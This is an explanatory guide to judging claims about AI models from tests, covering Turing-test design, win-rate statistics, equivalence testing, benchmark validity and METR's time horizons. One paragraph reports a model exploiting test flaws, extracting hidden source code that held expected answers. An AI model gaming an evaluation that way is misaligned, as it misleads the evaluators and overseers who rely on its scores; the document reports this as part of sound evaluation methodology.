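A test helps a forecaster judge a claim about an AI if the result would probably have been different had the claim been false. Conversation tests often fail this requirement because nobody has decided beforehand what claim is being tested.

### Choosing the claim and the tasks

Evaluators should write down the claim they are testing before the test, so that nobody can widen it after a good result. The claim should name a task, a standard and a range of cases, as in "This chatbot will correctly answer at least 95% of the enquiries that reach a benefits office." Saying only that a chatbot passed the Turing test makes no prediction about other work. A specific claim leads to a narrower conclusion, since a good result on benefits would not support a claim about tax.

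The range of test cases should reflect how often each kind comes up in real use. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 98% of simple enquiries and 60% of difficult ones. If 70% of real enquiries are simple, it will be right about 87% of the time. It would score 79% on a test with equal numbers of each, and its maker could get 98% by picking only simple ones. The range should also reflect what people choose to ask each model, since Vafa and colleagues prove that this choice can reverse the ranking of a better model and a worse one.

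Evaluators should therefore draw test cases at random from the stated range instead of letting the maker choose them. This is expensive because real work rarely comes with an answer key, so experts have to mark the results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of the models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that led its capabilities index. One organisation's work is also a narrow range, but no AI company chose it.

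A test needs more cases to detect rarer failures. If a system makes no mistakes in $n$ randomly chosen cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence). After three hundred flawless answers, this upper bound is about 1%. Ten flawless answers would make an excellent demonstration, but the failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

### Varying the conditions

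Live Turing tests have given conflicting results, and nobody can fully explain why, because the model, the prompt and the setting all changed from one experiment to the next. Researchers can separate the effects of these differences by testing every combination of model, prompt and setting.

For example, an experiment could cross two topic rules (one agreed subject or anything at all), two lengths (5 or 30 minutes) and two prompts (with or without a persona). With 50 games for each of the eight combinations, each factor splits all 400 games into two groups of 200, which is enough to measure its effect to within about 10 percentage points. Three separate experiments of that precision would need 1,200 games.

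The drawback is that each combination has only 50 games, so its own win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points. The experiment would also be poor at detecting whether one factor changes the effect of another, such as whether a persona stops working after 20 minutes. Researchers who mainly want to answer that question need several times as many games.

In a three-party game with a fixed time limit, the judge divides the time between two witnesses, and a machine can use it up by writing long replies. Temtsin and colleagues recommend letting the judge decide when to stop. They suggest booking about 23 minutes for a game against a machine, which would have been enough for 90% of their own games of that kind, and about 44 minutes for the version with a man and a woman.

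### Opponents and judges

Three-party games are stricter tests than two-party ones, but each one needs two people at the same time. They also need a weak program as a control, such as ELIZA in Jones and Bergen's experiments, to show that the judges are not choosing at random.

ELIZA is a crude check, however, because judges who can spot a keyword program from 1966 may still miss a large difference between a person and a modern model. Adding a control of middling quality, such as an older language model with the same persona, would show how small a difference the judges could detect, but it would leave fewer games for the systems being studied.

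The right judges for a test depend on the claim being tested. Turing said that the judge should not be an expert on machines, so Temtsin and colleagues excluded computer scientists and philosophers. Lay judges are suitable for estimating how many members of the public a machine would deceive. Researchers need the best judges they can get to find out whether the machine's conversation differs from a person's in any way that someone could notice.

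Jones and Bergen say they have yet to try using experts in AI or psychology as judges, paying judges for accuracy, or letting them practice with feedback. The earlier experiments with written profiles suggest that payment alone may do little to improve accuracy. An evaluation could include lay judges, experts and judges paid for accuracy, and report each group's results separately, but experts are scarce and a small group of them would give an imprecise result.

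### Prompts, attempts and effort

Researchers should finalize the prompt before the games that count. They still need to experiment with prompts first, since a careless one can make a capable model look weak, but they should do this on separate games or tasks.

METR follows this pattern when it tests models on software tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first adjust the model's tools and instructions on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all, and check whether it had enough computing budget to finish. Eliciting a model's abilities this carefully takes at least one or two weeks. Without this work, a reader could not tell whether a low score reflected the model or its setup.

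Most users won't have such a carefully adjusted setup, so a report should ideally include results with a plain one as well.

Evaluators should publish every attempt, including abandoned runs and rejected prompts, because readers need the number of attempts to correct for selection. With all the runs, readers can also calculate pass^k to see how consistent a system is. Once test questions are public, however, companies may train on them, deliberately or not, so METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private.

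A model can also pass a test by exploiting flaws in it. In a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) caught the model doing this, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR counted such runs. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. Outside evaluators often accept such terms in exchange for early access, but a favourable result is somewhat weaker evidence when the company could have blocked an unfavourable one.

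### How precise a win rate is

Even a perfectly designed test has an element of luck, because different judges on another day would give a different result. A 95% confidence interval expresses this. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For $x$ successes in $n$ games, with $\hat p = x/n$ and $z = 1.96$, a good method (the Wilson interval) gives

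$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

| Machine | Judged human | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eugene Goostman, 2014 | 10 of 30 | 33% | 19% to 51% |
| Griffin, one-minute calls | 26 of 54 | 48% | 35% to 61% |
| GPT-5 with persona, 15 minutes | 89 of 150 | 59% | 51% to 67% |

Goostman's interval extends well below 30%, so even someone who accepted 30% as the pass mark could not be confident the program would reach it again with new judges. The lower end of GPT-5's interval is just above 50%.

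When the true rate is near 50%, an interval of plus or minus $d$ requires about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{d^2}$$

games. For 5 percentage points, $d$ is 0.05 and $n$ is about 384. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would take four times as many, over 1,500 games. None of the live three-party results for a single machine and prompt comes from as many as 384 games.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for the researchers' choice of the best of five personas or for judges who believe that bad grammar proves someone is human.

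### Why "not significantly different" does not mean "the same"

A win rate "not significantly different from chance" means only that a true rate of 50% could easily have produced the result. A true rate of 35% might have produced it just as easily, and the smaller the experiment, the more rates are compatible with its result. Yet researchers often cite such a finding when they announce that a machine is indistinguishable from a person.

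GPT-4.5 without its persona won 32 of 76 games against online workers, or 42%, and passed by this rule. The 95% interval runs from 32% to 53%, so the judges' true accuracy might have been as high as 68%. Smaller experiments make passing even easier, which gives a company that wants to announce a pass a reason to recruit very few judges. If ELIZA has a true win rate of 23% and plays only 12 games, it needs at least three wins to avoid being significantly below chance, and it has about a 55% chance of getting them.

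An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the two are alike. It works in four steps.

1. Before the experiment, the researchers choose the largest difference they would be willing to ignore, say 10 percentage points.
2. They test whether the true win rate is above 40%.
3. They separately test whether it is below 60%.
4. They declare equivalence only if both tests succeed. In practice, the whole 90% confidence interval has to lie between 40% and 60%.

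The interval is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% chance of error in one direction.

Llama 3.1 with the persona won 84 of 151 games in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute study. The 90% interval for its win rate runs from 49% to 62%, so the result passes the usual test but narrowly fails to show equivalence with a 10-point margin. It would show equivalence with a 15-point margin. The margin is a judgment about what matters, and researchers who choose it after seeing the data can get whichever answer they prefer.

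Equivalence tests need large experiments. If the true win rate is exactly 50%, researchers need about 210 games for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 10 percentage points, and about 860 games for a margin of 5. GPT-4.5 with its persona would fail an equivalence test because judges picked it as the human too often. That result would correctly reject the claim that judges could not tell it from a person, since they could tell the two apart but attached the wrong labels. The claim that it deceives people at least as often as chance needs only a one-sided test, which GPT-4.5 passes easily.

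Uncertainty in the benchmark matters as much as uncertainty in the result. Temtsin and colleagues used 37 games between a man and a woman as their benchmark. The interval for the judges' accuracy in those games runs from 28% to 59%, so there were too few games to detect a modest difference from guessing. Estimating the difference in accuracy between these games and the ones against GPT-4-Turbo to within 5 points would take about 768 games of each kind. GPT-4-Turbo lost so heavily that the benchmark's imprecision did not affect the verdict, but the same imprecision would matter a great deal for a stronger model.

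### Why repeated games add less

The figure of 384 assumes that the games are independent. If one judge plays ten games, a habit such as trusting anyone who uses slang will affect all ten. The usual correction divides the number of games by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of games per judge and $\rho$ is how closely one judge's verdicts resemble each other, from 0 (no more than different judges' verdicts) to 1 (always the same).

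Suppose $\rho$ is 0.1. If 96 judges play four games each, the 384 games carry as much information as 295 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 5 points to 5.7. If 8 judges play 48 games each, the 384 games carry only as much information as 67 independent ones, and the margin is 12 points. No number of games played by a single judge would show how other judges would decide.

Jones and Bergen reduced the problem in their five-minute games by having each judge talk to GPT-4.5 with its persona at most once. But the judges also served as human witnesses, so one unusually dull person could have made several machines seem more human by comparison. Temtsin and colleagues avoided both problems by letting each person play only one game, so they needed 185 people for 74 games.

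### Whether the test measures what its name suggests

A precise measurement is of little use if the test measures the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review led by researchers at Oxford, examined 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to see how benchmark designers deal with construct validity, which is whether a benchmark measures the quality it is supposed to measure. The review warns that unnoticed gaps between a benchmark's tasks and that quality can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and to policy without solid evidence. It also provides a checklist for designers.

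One way to look for such gaps comes from psychology. A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with other measures of the same quality, and discriminant validity if its scores do not correlate too closely with measures of different qualities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these checks to 56 benchmarks.

As a measure of general capability, the Turing test does badly on the first check because GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 have similar win rates, and on the second because of the effect of GPT-4.5's persona prompt. Ordinary benchmarks also have some trouble with the second check. Mathematics and coding scores are so closely correlated that a "coding" score partly measures general capability, which is an advantage for someone who wants to assess that capability.

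Both checks require results for many systems on many tests. A more direct check is to predict how a system will do on work it has not tried, then see whether the prediction was right.

### Predicting success on new tasks

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) makes such predictions by comparing what a question demands with what a model can do.

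1. A language model rates each question on 18 scales, using written descriptions of each level from 0 to 5 and above. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge, and complications such as how unusual the question is. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic.
2. The researchers give the model being tested thousands of rated questions. Its ability on each scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success.
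3. A separate program learns from the ratings and results to predict the model's chance of answering a new question correctly. It also uses a rating of how easily someone could guess the answer.

A model with an ability of 2 on a scale will probably fail a question that requires a 4 on that scale, even if the model is strong on other scales. An average score would not show this. These ability scores do not depend on how other models perform, unlike those from factor analysis, so a weakness shared by every model still appears as a low score.

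Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 15 models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, using two measures of accuracy. Discrimination is the chance that the program gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the typical gap between the stated probability and the actual success rate. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly when the program predicts 74%, the gap is 4 percentage points.

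| Questions to predict | Demand scales | Fine-tuned language model | Word patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 (1 point) | 0.84 (4 points) | 0.81 (3 points) |
| From new tasks | 0.81 (2 points) | 0.79 (8 points) | 0.74 (5 points) |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 (4 points) | 0.69 (12 points) | 0.48 (11 points) |

The first figure in each cell is discrimination and the figure in brackets is calibration error. All three methods worked well on familiar tasks, but only the demand scales remained both fairly accurate and well calibrated on unfamiliar benchmarks. Unfamiliar benchmarks matter most to someone extrapolating from a test to a job. Predictions on them were worse for models that reason at length before answering, with discrimination of 0.71 for OpenAI's o1 compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o. The strongest models now reason this way, so the published accuracy may be too high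 for them.

There were also few very difficult questions, and only about 300 that tested understanding of other people. The scales are therefore weakest in an area that conversation relies on heavily. They also predict how a model will answer a complete question, not how it will do with a patient who forgets to mention a symptom.

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a predictable system can be safer than a more accurate one. A self-driving car that always sees pedestrians by day but often misses them at night can hand over to its driver at dusk, while a car that makes fewer mistakes but at random moments has no way to time the handover.

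PredictaBoard scores a language model together with a program that predicts its mistakes. One of its measures is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). A prediction of 90% scores 0.01 if the model succeeds and 0.81 if it fails, so the measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

The most useful measure for an organisation starts from the error rate it can tolerate, say 5%. The program refuses the questions the model seems most likely to get wrong, until the model's error rate on the rest is below that limit. The score is the share of questions that remain. A model with modest accuracy can score well if its failures are easy to predict.

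Most of the 492 pairs that Pacchiardi and colleagues tested did little better or worse than guessing. The best had a discrimination of about 0.7, and results were poorer on an unfamiliar benchmark. If users could tolerate a 20% error rate, the best pairs could keep a good share of the questions. That share fell sharply at 10%, and below 5% almost no questions remained. These programs relied on the wording of the questions, much like the word-pattern method in the table. They may have done worse than that method did on familiar tasks because PredictaBoard's training questions all came from one benchmark, while Zhou's came from 20 benchmarks of very different difficulty.

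People have the same trouble. In a 2024 exercise by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, cited by Pacchiardi and colleagues, people only marginally beat guessing when they predicted whether GPT-4 would answer a question correctly. Anyone who feels sure of what a model can do after chatting with it could write down 20 such predictions, with a probability for each, and score them against the model's answers.

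### Time horizons

METR's time horizon expresses ability in a unit that policymakers already understand, the time a skilled person needs for a task. METR times people on software, machine-learning and security tasks, gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. If $t$ is the human time for a task, the model's chance of success is roughly

$$\sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big),$$

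where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch AI's index and $\beta$ sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. The time horizon $h$ is the length at which the chance is 50%. If $h$ is four hours and $\beta$ is 0.7, the model should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about one hour.

The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works, which is usually much less. Nor does it mean that the model has an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

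METR acknowledges that its method is imprecise. In a January 2026 note, it gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (METR, 2026). Intervals had historically extended by a factor of about two in each direction, but they widened as models mastered most of the tasks. When METR enlarged its task set that month and re-estimated 14 models, most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals (METR, 2026).

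The shape of the curve also adds uncertainty. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that other reasonable curve shapes could lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and double their 80% horizons. There were only about 230 tasks, and none took a person more than 30 hours. In May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had.

Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs depend on background knowledge and other people. Models performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. A policymaker should not take an eight-hour horizon to mean that a model can do a day's work in an office.

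In November 2026, METR reported that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving on tasks that a program can mark. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. For forecasting, the long-run trend in well-specified software work is more reliable than any one model's figure, and both are much more reliable than an extrapolation to work that requires judgment.

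### Reading an announcement

Suppose a company announces that its chatbot "has passed the Turing test" and is ready to answer the public's questions about benefits. In ten-minute three-party games, 33 of 60 judges picked the chatbot as the human (all figures in this example are invented). An adviser to the benefits office could assess the announcement as follows.

1. **Write down the claim that matters.** The office needs a chatbot that answers 95% of its enquiries correctly. Whether people mistake it for a person is a separate question.
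2. **Choose a starting probability.** About one in five similar products that the office has tried was good enough, so the adviser starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4.
3. **Check the result.** The win rate is 55%, with an interval from 42% to 67%. The company does not say how many prompts it tried. If each of four prompts had a true win rate of 45%, the best would reach 55% about 27% of the time, compared with 8% for a single prompt.
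4. **Compare how often good and poor products would produce this announcement.** Most current language models can chat convincingly with the right persona, whether or not they know the benefit rules. The adviser guesses that 60% of good products and 40% of poor ones would get such a result and publicise it. The likelihood ratio is 1.5.
5. **Multiply.** The odds become 1.5 to 4, which is a probability of 27%.
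6. **Ask for evidence that would separate the two.** The office draws 30 past enquiries at random from its own records. Caseworkers mark the chatbot's answers without knowing who wrote them, and 28 are right.

The adviser assumes that poor products answer 80% of enquiries correctly. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time has a 26% chance of scoring exactly 28 out of 30 on the sample, while one that is right 80% of the time has a 3.4% chance. The likelihood ratio is about 7.7, so the probability that the chatbot is the 95% kind rises from 27% to 74%.

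Colleagues who disagree about the starting point can use the same two ratios.

| Starting probability | After the announcement | After 30 sampled enquiries |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 38% |
| 20% | 27% | 74% |
| 50% | 60% | 92% |

The adviser should also vary the guesses in step 4. With a ratio of 3 instead of 1.5, the announcement would raise the estimate from 20% to 43%, still too low to justify buying the chatbot on that evidence alone.

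The assumption about poor products matters more. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time would score 28 about as often as one that is right 95% of the time, so the office cannot tell them apart with this sample. If that difference matters to claimants, the office needs to mark about 200 enquiries.

At 74%, there is still a one-in-four chance that the chatbot is not good enough, which is too high to let it answer claimants unsupervised. It may be low enough for a trial in which staff check each reply before sending it. The trial should use enquiries from real claimants in their own words, because the enquiries in the office's records may already include details that a caseworker had to ask for.
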